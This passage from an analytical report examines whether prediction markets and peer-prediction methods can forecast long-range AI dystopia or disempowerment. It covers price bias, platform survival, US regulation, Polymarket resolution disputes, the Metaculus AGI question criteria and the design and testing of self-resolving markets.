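Some bettors have chosen events after which the winner could probably collect. Caplan, in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, describes a wager on whether AI will change the world economy dramatically, for better or worse, by the end of 2044. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if Caplan, his opponent, judges that any of the listed changes plausibly occurred. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out a bet that the philosopher William MacAskill, the economist Benjamin Moll and three others made in August on whether US real GDP per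 person will rise at least 15% above its previous peak within a single year by the end of 2033. One side staked $60,000 and the other $240,000, so they break even at a 20% chance. The indicator is similar to the one in Karger and colleagues' chain, but the bet doesn't show what the bettors think of dystopia, since such growth could come with or without one.

### Bias in markets that have already settled

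Page and Clemen tested their theory on more than 500,000 transactions in 1,787 markets on Intrade, an exchange popular in the 2000s. Events priced at 20% happened 15.3% of the time, and events priced at 80% happened 87.4% of the time. Prices were too close to 50%, especially in political markets and when more than 100 days remained. The longest market ran for 649 days.

The cost of waiting can explain why the errors lean towards 50%. Maresca cites an argument from a 2012 paper by Antweiler that the cheaper side of a bet needs less money for the same expected gain. Someone who pays 18 cents for a YES share worth 20 expects to make 11%. Someone who pays 78 cents for a NO share worth 80 expects less than 3%, and has a stronger reason to put the money elsewhere. Unlikely events therefore tend to be overpriced. For an unlikely dystopia, this effect pushes the price up while the collection problem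 pushes it down, and no one can tell from the price which effect is larger.

Under this theory, nobody on Intrade should have paid more than 95 cents for a contract with at least a year to run when savings accounts paid 5%, but some traders did. Page and Clemen suggest that these traders enjoyed gambling or wanted to influence the price that others saw. In a market on AI dystopia, a campaigner could buy YES to attract attention, and nobody would profit by pushing the price back down.

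Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, found a similar pattern in 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket. Le measured how far prices would have to be stretched away from 50%, on a log-odds scale, to match the outcomes. A slope of 1 means prices need no stretching, and a larger slope means they are too close to 50%. On Kalshi, the average slope was 0.99 in the last hour before a market closed and 1.32 when the close was more than a month away. For political contracts at the longer range, it was 1.73. Using this slope alone, a political contract at 10 cents corresponds to a probability of about 2%. Entertainment was an exception, with a slope of 0.96. Le's longest category is "beyond one month", so the study doesn't distinguish two months from two years.

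Biased prices can still be useful. *Prediction Market Accuracy in the Long Run* (Berg, Nelson and Rietz, 2008) compared an election market with 964 polls over five US presidential campaigns and found that the market was closer to the result 74% of the time. This is good evidence that market prices are useful some months ahead, for a kind of event that recurs every four years and has an undisputed definition.

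Maresca tried to isolate the effect of interest by simulation. Ten AI agents traded contracts with a true probability of 5% or 95%, which they had to estimate from private samples. Extending the wait from four days to two years added 0.72 percentage points to the average pricing error, far below the 6 points that Antweiler's theory predicted. But the share of the agents' wealth in the market fell from 75% to 17%. Paying interest at the risk-free rate brought that share back to 62% and removed about 83% of the added error.

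This is encouraging for markets that last two years. It is also consistent with the price range derived above, which runs from 4.6% to 12.2% for a 5% event two years away. A wrong price could persist anywhere in that range, but the range doesn't predict where the price will settle. Maresca dropped the most cautious agents after a pilot because they hardly traded, which probably makes the problem look smaller than it is. The agents also knew that the event would resolve on time and that the winners would be paid.

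### Whether the site will still be there

Intrade stopped trading in March 2013, two months before the journal issue with Page and Clemen's article came out. A site with a 1% chance of closing each year has a 48% chance of lasting until 2100, and at 2% a year the chance falls to 22%. If traders lose everything when the site closes, YES and NO shares lose value in the same proportion. With a 22% chance that the site lasts, a YES share on the dystopia with a 10% chance is worth 0.12 cents and a NO share 1.1 cents, which widens the range to between 0.1% and 99%. An orderly closure that returned people's money would do less damage, but traders would then be betting partly on how the owners would divide it.

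A currency can also change while the site survives. In 2024 Manifold began selling 1,000 mana for a dollar instead of 100. Later that year it introduced a second currency that users could redeem for cash, which it withdrew in 2025. After the first change, mana bought at the old rate for a market ending in 2150 could be replaced for a tenth of what it had cost. Such a devaluation affects YES and NO equally, but it gives people a good reason not to hold a position for a century.

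The resolver may disappear before the site does, and Isaac King has a succession plan for his market in case that happens. Companies also change how markets are resolved. Polymarket has told users to expect a new system for rewards and resolution, and that they will have to migrate their positions to it.

According to a Kalshi rule filing, if nobody can determine the outcome because data are missing, the exchange decides how to divide the money fairly between the two sides. A contract that names a defunct source might end this way, and the traders' profit would then depend on what the exchange's managers in 2100 consider fair. The exchange is also more likely to close or lose its data in a dystopia than in a free society, which further lowers the YES holder's chance of collecting.

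### Legal conditions for a real-money contract

It isn't clear whether any real-money exchange has listed a contract on AI dystopia by 2100. The markets Polymarket lists as eligible for its holding reward are all political, and the latest-dated ones concern the 2028 US elections. That list doesn't cover every market on the exchange, so a longer contract may exist.

In the United States, such a contract would have to satisfy the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates Kalshi and Polymarket US. Milbank's *CFTC Proposes a Comprehensive Framework for Prediction Markets* (2026) explains that the law lets the CFTC block event contracts as contrary to the public interest if they involve unlawful conduct, terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or similar activity. The commission proposed new rules on when to block contracts in June and approved the final version on December 4,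 2026. According to The Block's *CFTC moves to cement sports betting oversight with public interest rule* (2026), the rule takes effect in 60 days and will limit contracts on terrorism, assassination, war and gaming.

Congress may go further. On November 19 the Senate passed the DEATH BETS Act, which would ban contracts tied to terrorism, assassination, war, US military operations or an individual's death (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Senate passes first-ever prediction market bill as Democrats turn up heat*). The bill now goes to the House. An exchange may also drop a contract without a legal order. Polymarket removed a market on whether a nuclear weapon would detonate after criticism on social media, according to The Block's *Senate passes 'Death Bets Act' to ban prediction market contracts* (2026).

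Neither the CFTC's list of activities nor the one in the Senate bill mentions AI or dystopia, so the wording of the contract would matter. A regulator could reasonably treat a contract on extinction as a bet on death, since it pays if everyone dies. A contract that pays only if there is a coup or police terror might count as involving unlawful conduct or war. A contract on peaceful disempowerment would be the easiest to defend on these grounds.

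Regulators consider whether a contract is readily susceptible to manipulation. Katten's *Game Plan or Game Changer* mentions this concern in its account of the proposal. PTG (2026), a trading group, told the CFTC that settlement should rest on objective, verifiable data. "Great harm" or "loss of human control" wouldn't meet that standard, and traders could try to influence whoever judged the outcome. A contract on labour's share of US income would come much closer to meeting it, but would cover only part of what people mean by disempowerment.

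## What recorded disputes show

No market on a distant AI dystopia or on disempowerment has reached its resolution date, so there has been no resolution to dispute. The only direct evidence is traders' arguments in the comments. Disputes over bets on other subjects are indirect evidence, because most of those bets ran for days or months and concerned much simpler outcomes than a dystopia.

### Arguments under the Five Worlds markets

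Traders have already found plenty to argue about under Manifold's two markets on the five AI worlds, which both run until 2150.

| What traders asked | Main source of indeterminacy |
|---|---|
| Does it count as AI-Dystopia if wealth and power become concentrated? | How to weigh different harms |
| How great is "great harm"? | Degree |
| Could anyone tell whether AI or automation in general was to blame? | Causation |
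| Is it AI-Fizzle if a world war stops AI development? | Causation |
| What if there are several AI gods and only some are benevolent? | Whose experience counts |
| What if AI just keeps improving and nobody can say when the "AI future" began? | Degree |

The market that Manifold's moderators will settle partly answers the first question, since its text lists the enrichment of a tiny elite among the features of AI-Dystopia. But a resolver would still have to weigh the enrichment of a few trillionaires against whatever everyone else had gained. The list of harms that ChatGPT wrote in reply to the question about "great harm" has the same problem. The person who posted it accepted the examples only on the assumption that AI didn't do enough good to cancel them out, so a resolver would have to measure the harm and then subtract the good.

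The trader who doubted that anyone could separate AI from automation asked what would then distinguish AI-Dystopia from AI-Fizzle, and suggested it might be whether AI was in the foreground or background of everyday life. Two resolvers could therefore agree about every job lost by 2150 and still disagree about whether AI had had a huge impact or hardly any.

A comment under Manifold's moderator-settled market described how a war might stop AI. In this scenario, countries race to build superintelligence, and one that sees it will lose escalates to a nuclear conflict. AI would have had little effect as a technology, as AI-Fizzle requires, but the race to build it would have caused the war.

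The same market's text contains no answer to the question about several gods. If one AI looked after its people well and another neglected them, the creator of the other market could split the payout between Singularia and AI-Dystopia, but the moderators have no stated rule for doing so.

None of these questions is about permanence, probably because AI-Dystopia doesn't have to be permanent. A market on permanent disempowerment would also raise the question of whether the disempowerment was permanent.

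In a few comments on two play-money markets, readers found gaps in the wording even without a dystopia to argue over. These comments are too little evidence to estimate how often people would dispute a real verdict. The gaps may persist because traders have little need to close them. Someone asked how the moderator-settled market would resolve and what the point of buying was. Another trader answered that the perceived probability might rise, which would let buyers sell at a profit.

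### How Polymarket settles a dispute

Polymarket has a formal procedure for disputes and keeps a public record of them. It relies on UMA, a system in which holders of a cryptocurrency token of the same name vote on contested outcomes. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle Is Not Enough*, and Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, describe how it works:

1. When a market opens, a program on the blockchain stores its rules and sends UMA a request for an outcome.
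2. Once the outcome seems clear, someone proposes it and puts up a bond, typically $750.
3. A challenge period begins. If nobody objects before it ends, the proposal becomes final.
4. Anyone who objects has to put up an equal bond. The first challenge normally cancels the proposal and starts a new round.
5. If someone also challenges the new proposal, the question can go to a vote. Token holders who have staked (deposited) tokens can choose yes, no, unknown or too early. "Unknown" pays half to each side, and "too early" keeps the question open.
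6. The program records the result, and holders of winning shares collect their money.

On the newer versions of Polymarket's contracts, the median time from a second challenge to settlement was between about three and four days.

*Mantic Monday* explains the voters' incentives. People who vote with the losing side lose tokens to the winners, so each voter does best by predicting how the others will vote. When everyone can see the truth, it is the obvious answer for strangers to agree on. When the wording is unclear, voters must guess how others will read it. They also have a reason to protect UMA's reputation, because their tokens would lose value if people stopped trusting it. Kalshi uses a much simpler method, in which a member of staff decides.

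### A suit and a mineral deal

The best-known Polymarket dispute is about whether Volodymyr Zelensky wore a suit. Ukraine's president usually dresses in military style and had vowed not to wear a suit until the war was over. Traders bet more than $100 million on whether he would wear one in a given month. At Pope Francis's funeral in 2025 he wore a smart jacket that was arguably part of a suit. Most news organisations avoided calling it a suit, and the UMA voters decided that it didn't count as one.

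Over the next few months Zelensky kept wearing similar outfits, and journalists began to call them suits. The voters were supposed to follow both their earlier rulings and the media consensus, which now conflicted. They switched sides several times before settling on "no". A well-known menswear commentator told *Wired* that the outfit met the technical definition of a suit but "most people would not think of that as a suit".

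Everyone had seen the photographs, so better evidence wouldn't have helped. Liu and colleagues exclude the case from their analysis of secure voting because it may have had no single correct answer. Tying the market to media usage didn't help either, because that usage changed while people were betting. The Manifold question on the end of American democracy relies on news organisations' declarations, so it could have the same problem with the word "democracy".

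In the second dispute, voters reached the wrong result even though the facts were clear. Traders traded about $7 million in a market on whether Ukraine would accept a US mineral deal before April 2025. In February the two countries seemed to have reached an agreement, but voters decided that it didn't count, and it later collapsed. *Mantic Monday* reports that in March a group of YES holders waited until Polymarket's staff were out of the office and few people were voting, then argued again that the February agreement was enough.

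With two minutes left in the vote, a Polymarket employee announced that the answer should be no. Voters nearly always follow such announcements, but most had no time to change their votes. Polymarket's representatives saw that yes was going to win and changed their recommendation to yes. The final vote was 99% yes, although Liu and colleagues say that the countries had reached no qualifying agreement.

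The Block, a news site, reported that Polymarket blamed an unprecedented "governance attack" by a UMA "whale", someone who holds a very large number of tokens. *Mantic Monday* blames a group instead, but describes this as the only case in its collection in which the voting system really broke down.

Liu and colleagues estimated how often such an attack could be worth its cost. An attacker needs 65% of the vote and could gain at most roughly the open interest, the total value of the positions traders still hold in the market. Liu and colleagues had usable figures for 3,029 challenged markets, and in 24 of them the open interest was worth more than 65% of the tokens voters had staked. The true number of vulnerable markets may be higher, because attackers who win the vote keep their tokens. An attacker could also buy shares in the wrong outcome for almost nothing once the right one seemed certain.

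### Traders who lose on a technicality

Some traders use the word "rulescuck" for a person who predicts an event correctly but loses because of the small print. *Mantic Monday* introduced the word in January 2026 with a market on whether Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, would be out of power by the end of the month. Traders had put about $6 million into the market and gave him a 20% chance of losing power. The criteria counted him as out of power if he resigned, was detained, otherwise lost his position or was "prevented from fulfilling his duties".

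The column's example is hypothetical, not a recorded dispute. Khamenei gets stuck in a lift for half an hour and misses an important meeting. No sensible resolver would say the lift had ended his rule, but the criteria set no minimum length of time. The opposite case is more relevant to disempowerment. A leader could keep his title and attend every meeting while generals, or an AI system, made all the decisions. A resolver would have to decide whether signing their orders counted as carrying out his duties.

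On January 3, 2026, the United States bombed Venezuela, captured its president, Nicolás Maduro, and announced that it would run the country, a claim it later withdrew. Polymarket had a market on whether the US would invade. The rules defined an invasion as "a military offensive intended to establish control over any portion of Venezuela", and the market resolved NO because the US didn't seem to be trying to hold territory. YES traders were unhappy, since many people would call the operation an invasion. The definition depends on intent, which is hard to establish even for people. A question that counts only AI systems that seek power would need a similar judgement about software.

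The data source can also be wrong. A Polymarket market on whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad named the maps of the Institute for the Study of War as its source. A few hours before the market was due to resolve, the institute's map falsely showed the town in Russian hands. Polymarket resolved the market as "yes", and the supposed Russian advance then disappeared from the map. The institute called the false edit unapproved and dismissed a member of staff. Kalshi used the first figures in the *New York Times* for a market on the Oscars' television audience. The newspaper published higher figures the next day, but Kalshi decided the first article had met the criteria.

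Other markets had trouble with dates or with the list of options. Traders sued Polymarket over its ruling on whether Strategy, a company that holds Bitcoin, had sold any before a deadline. The company had sold some before the deadline but disclosed the sale after it. The same problem could affect a question on disempowerment by 2100 if people discovered in 2110 that they had lost control in 2098.

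Officials declared both Magnus Carlsen and Ian Nepomniachtchi winners of the 2024 World Blitz chess championship. Saguillo, Kiffer and Suarez-Tangil (2025), in *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, point out that the format of Polymarket's market on the event allowed only one option to be true. Any market on AI outcomes that required a single winner would have the same problem if the world had both good and bad AI gods.

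### How often people dispute an outcome

Most outcomes are not disputed. Nechepurenko reconstructed Polymarket's settlement history from blockchain records of 185,550 questions opened by November 30, 2025. People proposed 159,447 outcomes and challenged 1,604 of them, or about 1%. Of those challenges, 253 came after an earlier challenge or reset had started a new round, when a question can go to a vote.

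The rate varied between versions of Polymarket's contracts, from 2.6% on one older version to 0.26% on the newest. The newest version lets UMA restrict who can make proposals, which may have prevented some careless ones. But the versions may also have handled different kinds of question, so the restriction may not explain the lower rate.

Even the 1% figure is weak evidence about a dystopia market. On the newer contracts, the median question received its first proposal between two and nine days after opening, and many Polymarket questions are about things like sports results. The figure also counts every question equally, regardless of how much money is at stake. Nechepurenko's paper is a single-author preprint, but anyone can check the blockchain records behind it.

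Liu and colleagues looked at what happened to outcomes that people did dispute. They collected 3,323 UMA votes from before June 2026 and sorted them by result:

| Result of the vote | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Too early | 1,792 | 53.9% |
| Yes | 823 | 24.8% |
| No | 640 | 19.3% |
| Unknown | 68 | 2.0% |

In more than half the cases, someone had proposed an outcome before the rules allowed one. These mistakes are mostly harmless, and the remedy is to wait. The other categories don't show why people disagreed. The suit dispute ended in a "no", so disputes over meaning can be counted among the ordinary yes and no results. The 2% for "unknown" is therefore a poor estimate of the share of disputes about ambiguous wording. One also can't combine these votes with Nechepurenko's figures to get a trend, because the two papers use different records and end at different dates.

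Polymarket also changes or explains its rules while people are trading. Nechepurenko found 1,549 clarifications by question creators, affecting 1,350 questions, or 0.7% of the total. In 83% of the cases he could place in a question's history, the clarification came after the question had gone to UMA but before anyone had proposed an outcome. On the newer contracts, this usually means the market was already open, so some people had bought shares before they saw the final explanation of what they were betting on. A few clarifications appeared after settlement, although the records don't show that any changed a result.

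### The cause of a pandemic

A 2017 bet between the astronomer Martin Rees and the psychologist Steven Pinker is closer to the subject of AI catastrophe. Rees predicted that a biological attack or "bioerror", by which he meant an accident with the same effect as a terrorist attack, would cause a million casualties in one event. The casualties had to occur within a six-month period starting no later than the end of 2020. The loser would pay $400 to charity.

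COVID-19 easily caused enough deaths to meet the bet's threshold. The terms named public health bodies to count casualties, but the dispute was about the virus's origin. Rees had won if it escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan, but not if it spread naturally from animals. About a year and a half into the pandemic, UnHerd noted that the bet's period had expired but nobody had settled it.

In 2022 Rees and Pinker agreed on a new rule. Rees would win if, by the end of 2024, at least two of eleven named public health agencies had stated that a laboratory leak was more likely than not. When the science writer Matt Ridley checked the list shortly before the deadline, none of the agencies had made such a statement, he thought none would, and one, Public Health England, no longer existed.

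Ridley believes the virus came from the laboratory, so his complaint about the outcome isn't neutral. But when he asked the two men for their views, Rees said the odds had tilted towards a laboratory origin, and Pinker put the probability at 0.6 while still expecting to win the bet. Both therefore thought Rees's prediction had probably come true, even though Pinker was about to win under the rule they had agreed on.

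The deadline for Pinker's bet with Rees has passed, and Pinker should have won unless two agencies issued a statement at the last moment. It isn't clear whether Rees has paid.

The new rule let them end the bet, but it replaced a question about a virus with one about what agencies would say in public. An agency's silence counted against Rees, whatever the reason for it. A dystopia question that required official bodies to blame AI would have the same bias towards no. People may also have good reasons not to want an answer. Rees told Ridley, "I hope we never do find out what happened in Wuhan", because he thought identifying a villain would worsen relations between the United States and China. An official finding that one country's AI had caused a global disaster could be at least as dangerous.

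### The AGI question and the missing prize

In 2020 Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asked Metaculus users for a date and gave the question until 2200 to resolve. About 1,700 people have made forecasts. The criteria also appeared under a more ambitious title, Metaculus' *When will the first artificial general intelligence system be devised*. They required a single system that could do four things:

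1. reliably pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a program from a person, "of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize";
2. score at least 90% on a test of common sense in which one has to work out what a pronoun refers to;
3. reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the US college admissions test, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
4. learn to explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* in less than 100 hours of play.

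The Loebner Prize, a contest for chatbots, seems to have lapsed after 2019. In September 2021, Metaculus asked *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021). The median answer from five forecasters was 2031. Metaculus closed the question as "Ambiguous" after about a month, although it was due to stay open until 2025.

The AGI question can still be resolved without the contest because it requires a test "of the type" that would win the medal. But someone now has to decide how long the test should last, who should judge it and how hard the judges should try to expose the program. These decisions matter because the Turing test may be the hardest of the four criteria to meet. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that it is, because it's the only one in which people try to make the system fail.

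The SAT condition now has a different problem, because developers train their best models on much of the public internet, which almost certainly contains more than ten SAT exams. A model could therefore solve research-level mathematics and still fail this criterion because of its training data. A developer might have to train a separate model without the exams to meet the condition, and would have little commercial reason to do so.

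Few people who say "AGI" have such conditions in mind. Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* started from the Metaculus forecast but required industry experts to agree that AGI had arrived. One trader bet on no because of the Atari game and the single-system requirement. Another refused to bet because they considered industry experts biased. A commenter on the Five Worlds market claimed that AI had already passed AGI by any reasonable definition, because it had helped them produce 1,100 lines of working code in three hours.

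A stricter Metaculus question requires a two-hour Turing test in which judges can also send images and audio. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies these criteria and runs until 2100. A date quoted for "AGI" is ambiguous unless the question is named, because a system could meet the less strict question's Atari and SAT criteria and still fail the two-hour test.

### Which failures get worse with time

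The longer a question stays open, the more likely its sources are to disappear. The Loebner medal was already in doubt in 2021, less than two years after the weak-AGI question opened, and that question could run for another 174 years. Words also have more time to change meaning. Journalists' use of "suit" shifted within months, and "dystopia" would have to keep its meaning for most of a century.

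Clarifications are also harder to get for long-range questions. Polymarket's creators could explain what they meant while the market was open, but whoever wrote a question due in 2100 will probably be dead by then. The list of possible outcomes is more likely to omit what happens, because events by 2150 may be much more surprising than two chess players sharing a title.

Borderline events, such as the raid on Venezuela, are a particular problem for questions that count something happening at any time before a deadline. If there is a 0.5% chance each year of an event that reasonable people would classify differently, the chance of at least one over 74 years is

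1 − 0.995⁷⁴ ≈ 31%

A question about conditions on a single day in 2100 avoids most of this problem.

The most common result in the UMA votes is that voters reject a proposal as premature and the market stays open, so a longer horizon makes little difference. The exception is a question about permanent disempowerment, because "too early" would be a reasonable answer every year. Vote-buying depends on how much money traders have in the market at the time of the vote, compared with the cost of controlling the vote, and not directly on the length of the question.

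Waiting before resolving a question gives a source time to correct its errors. The false map of Myrnohrad and the low Oscars figure would have done no harm if the rules had allowed a few days for corrections. Even a year's delay would matter little in a market that had been running since 2026.

Causes could become easier or harder to establish over time. Governments may eventually open their archives on the origin of COVID-19, or the remaining evidence may disappear. But investigators at least know roughly when and where the pandemic began. If people gradually lost control to AI over several decades and in many countries, there might be no single event to investigate.

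## Scoring forecasters against each other instead of the outcome

Most people who forecast an event in 2100 will never learn how well they did. Peer prediction avoids the delay by scoring a forecast against other people's forecasts instead of the outcome. An organiser could ask about AI dystopia this month and award the prizes next month. Forecasters would not have to lock up money for 74 years, and those who expect human extinction could collect their winnings before it happens.

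Forecasters who are scored against each other may stop reporting what they believe and try to guess what others will say. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2025) reviews more than 25 methods of this kind. In one, a game, two players see the same picture and win if they label it with the same word. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx should type "lynx", because the other player probably doesn't know the species, so the more exact answer isn't recorded.

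### Predicting a skilled panel

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a version for skilled forecasters. The organisers divide people with strong records into two groups that can't communicate. Each forecaster tries to predict the other group's median forecast, and the reward falls with the square of the error. If the other group's median is 10%, someone who said 14% loses four times as much as someone who said 12%.

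The paper uses an invented example to explain why scoring forecasters against each other could produce careful answers. Anna, Bob and Charlie estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if all three give the same number. They could say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Any of these answers is stable once all three have chosen it, because nobody gains by changing alone. But only 500 million is stable if Anna always does the serious modelling, Bob and Charlie know that someone does, and everyone expects serious modelling to lead to the same answer.

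A question about dystopia is likely to fail the last of these conditions. Anna can improve her estimate of how likely a world of labour camps is through serious work, but she can't learn from that work whether Bob would count a rich, peaceful country run by AI as a dystopia.

Karger and colleagues acknowledge four ways in which forecasters could depart from their honest views, and suggest a remedy for each:

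- They may expect the other group to be biased and copy the bias. The organisers should recruit people whom everyone knows to be accurate.
- They may ignore private knowledge that the other group lacks. Large teams that share information make this less likely. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%.
- They may be lazy. Organisers can require visible contributions to the discussion and have outside judges rate the reasoning.
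- They may collude with a friend in the other group. Anonymity and additional groups make this harder.

### An experiment with answers

In June 2021 the researchers tested the method on questions whose answers they could check. They asked people recruited online to forecast ten quantities for June 30, including COVID-19 cases in New York, the price of oil, the temperature in Sydney and the number of earthquakes worldwide. After exclusions, 1,284 people remained in three randomly assigned groups. The researchers offered one group $100 prizes for the forecasts closest to the outcome, and another the same prizes for the forecasts closest to those of a panel of superforecasters. They told the third group that they would not score its forecasts and would award the prizes at random. Seventeen superforecasters also answered the questions.

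The table shows each group's median error in standard deviations, relative to the average error of the unscored group. Lower numbers are better. The "best guess" column uses only the middle of each person's forecast, while the "full range" column uses all five points they gave, from a very low outcome to a very high one.

| Group | People | Best guess | Full range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unscored | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
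| Scored against the outcome | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Scored against superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

On best guesses, the two scored groups did about equally well, and both beat the unscored group. On the full range, people scored against the outcome did slightly better than people scored against the panel (a statistically significant difference, p = 0.03). This matters for questions about catastrophe, where people want to know the extremes of a forecast. The two scored groups spent similar amounts of time on the survey, so predicting a panel doesn't seem to have reduced effort.

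The experiment is good evidence that people will work to predict a panel they respect, but weaker evidence for the full method. Lehmann points out that participants predicted a separate panel of superforecasters instead of a group like their own, and may have assumed that the panel would be close to the truth. The panel also competed for prizes based on what happened on June 30, so participants were predicting people who had a reason to be accurate. On a question about 2100, nobody in either group would be scored on the outcome.

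### An experiment without answers

The second study came closer to the intended use. In the summer of 2020, the researchers recruited two teams of about a dozen forecasters with excellent records. Over two weeks, the teams forecast US deaths from COVID-19 in 2020 and 2021, first assuming no sudden change in policy and then under eleven policies and two combinations of them. The policies included a federal mask mandate, a three-week stay-at-home order and a $20 billion prize for a vaccine. Each forecaster's bonus depended on how close their forecasts were to the other team's median.

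The teams ranked the policies in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for deaths avoided in 2020. They estimated that combining masks with a stay-at-home order would save the most lives that year, more than 40,000. But the study couldn't test whether these estimates were accurate, because nobody can count the deaths that would have occurred under a mandate the government never imposed.

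Karger and colleagues compared the ranking with later research instead. The ranking agreed with a European study that found bans on large gatherings relatively ineffective, but the teams rated stay-at-home orders more highly than several other studies did. *Mantic Monday 11/15*, a 2021 column on Astral Codex Ten, doubts that even perfect agreement would mean much, because forecasters could find the best paper on the subject and report its results.

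The forecasts of total deaths were much too low compared with official figures. The median forecast for 2020 was 280,000, but the United States reported just under 379,000. For 2021 the median was about 110,000, but nearly 317,000 people had died by the end of September, almost three times the full-year forecast. The ranking of policies could still be right, because one policy can save more lives than another whatever the total. But the forecasters greatly underestimated deaths even though they had excellent records, a financial reason to agree and strong agreement about policy.

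In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of 19 forecasters said they had always reported their exact beliefs. The other seven had sometimes reported forecasts that differed from their beliefs, but by only about 15% on average.

### A market that settles itself

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed a market that can pay people without ever learning the outcome. It works as follows:

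1. Forecasters arrive one at a time. Each has some private information and can see all the earlier reports.
2. Each forecaster reports a probability once.
3. After every report there is a small fixed chance, α, that the market ends.
4. When it ends, the last forecaster's report becomes the reference.
5. The last *k* forecasters receive a flat fee. Everyone else receives a payment based on how much closer to the reference they moved the market.

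The organiser can choose α to control how long the market lasts. An organiser who wants to score about 50 people and pay a flat fee to another ten should set α to 1/60. Each forecaster then has about a 15% chance of being among the last ten.

The payment uses negative cross-entropy, which is the logarithmic score averaged over the reference's probabilities. If the reference is *r* and the forecaster reports *q*, the score is

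*S* = *r* ln *q* + (1 − *r*) ln(1 − *q*)

Suppose the market asks whether there will be an AI dystopia by 2100, and the last forecaster says 10%. The scores for reporting 10% and 20% are

0.1 ln 0.1 + 0.9 ln 0.9 ≈ −0.325

0.1 ln 0.2 + 0.9 ln 0.8 ≈ −0.362

A forecaster who moved the market from 20% to 10% gains the difference, 0.037, and one who moved it from 10% to 20% loses the same amount. These scores would be the same whether or not there was a dystopia in 2100.

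The last forecaster's estimate can substitute for the outcome because they have seen everyone else's reports and so know more than anyone before them. If everyone is honest, an earlier forecaster's best guess at that final estimate is their own current estimate, because anyone who expected the final one to be higher should already have raised their own.

However, an early report also influences later ones, so a forecaster can gain by misreporting. In an example from Srinivasan and colleagues, the first forecaster believes the probability is 49%, and the second has almost no information and will copy the first. An honest first report scores about −0.693. A first report of 99% scores about −0.055, because the second forecaster agrees and two matching confident reports score better than two matching uncertain ones. The flat fees solve this problem by ensuring that at least *k* more people report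 after any scored forecaster. If *k* is large enough, the later forecasters' own information outweighs the false report.

Under five assumptions, the paper proves that honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can expect to gain by lying if everyone else is honest:

- forecasters are rational, care only about their expected payment and know this about one another;
- they all start with the same probabilities and differ only in what they have learned since;
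- different private information always leads to different beliefs, so people can work out from a report what its author knew;
- apart from what it reveals about the outcome, one person's information says nothing about another's;
- everyone's information is worth something, but nobody's is close to conclusive.

The second and fourth assumptions are hard to believe for AI risk. The sceptics and concerned participants in Rosenberg and colleagues' study still disagreed widely after two months of debate, which would be very odd if they had started with the same probabilities. People who forecast AI catastrophe also tend to read the same essays and papers, so later reports may repeat an early mistake instead of outweighing it.

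The proof also assumes that the question has a single yes or no answer, even if nobody ever sees it. Extinction questions meet this assumption, but the answer to a dystopia question may depend on how people read it.

Everyone could also report the same number regardless of what they know. The payment rule discourages this, because a report that doesn't move the market earns nothing. But the rule wouldn't discourage traders who had all decided to read "dystopia" as "mass unemployment", because they would earn normal rewards for informative reports about unemployment.

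When a Manifold creator uses the market's own probabilities as a guide to the outcome, there is no random ending or flat fee to stop the last traders from influencing the number that determines their payment.

### Tests with real people

Srinivasan and colleagues say experiments are the most important next step for their design. Lehmann calls the evidence for peer prediction as a whole "sparse and weak" and doesn't yet recommend the methods for science, policy or business. One reason is that many of them are too complicated to explain to participants, and people can't respond to incentives they don't understand.

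The first experiment on one of the original peer-prediction methods appeared in 2014. Online workers who played a simple game repeatedly quickly learned to coordinate on false reports that paid more than the truth, while people who received a fixed payment were more honest. The game made cheating unusually easy and honest reporting took no effort, so this doesn't prove that expert forecasters would do the same. A 2020 experiment was meant to inform long-term forecasting, but its participants did worse than random guessing on average, and Lehmann thinks its methods had little to do with the long term.

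Lehmann describes a more encouraging result from a 2025 study of unlikely events by Atanasov and colleagues, in which scoring people against a combination of other forecasts improved accuracy about as much as Brier scoring did. This is relevant because many questions about AI catastrophe concern events that people consider unlikely, although the researchers in this study could check the answers.

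Part of the benefit may come from participants' expectations rather than from the formula. In several experiments, researchers told participants that honest answers would earn them the most, without explaining how. In one, people asked how much of their earnings they would hypothetically donate said 77%, people who had received this assurance said 47%, and people who had to hand over the money gave 44%. Some of the improvement in the 2021 experiment could likewise have come from people knowing that someone would judge their answers.

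Traders in replication markets bet on whether a published finding will hold up when other scientists repeat the study. When the repeat studies were delayed, organisers of some markets paid traders on the final prices instead, which is sometimes cited as a real example of self-resolution. But if traders expected a real replication to decide the outcome, they had the ordinary reason to bet on what they believed. Their trades therefore don't show how they would have behaved if they had known from the start that only the price would count.

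Lehmann notes that an organiser could elicit honest forecasts about ten studies if there were some chance of repeating at least one of them, because a proper scoring rule still works when the organiser applies it only occasionally. An organiser can't check a sample of forecasts about the twenty-first century this way, because nobody can repeat the century.

### Scores for predicting others in a tournament

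The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used peer scores on questions about human extinction. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy 2024) describes the design. About 170 people, half superforecasters and half specialists in subjects related to the risks, debated 59 questions. They first made their own forecasts, then discussed them with people of the same type, then joined a mixed group, and finally saw the forecasts and arguments of other groups. They could revise their answers after each stage.

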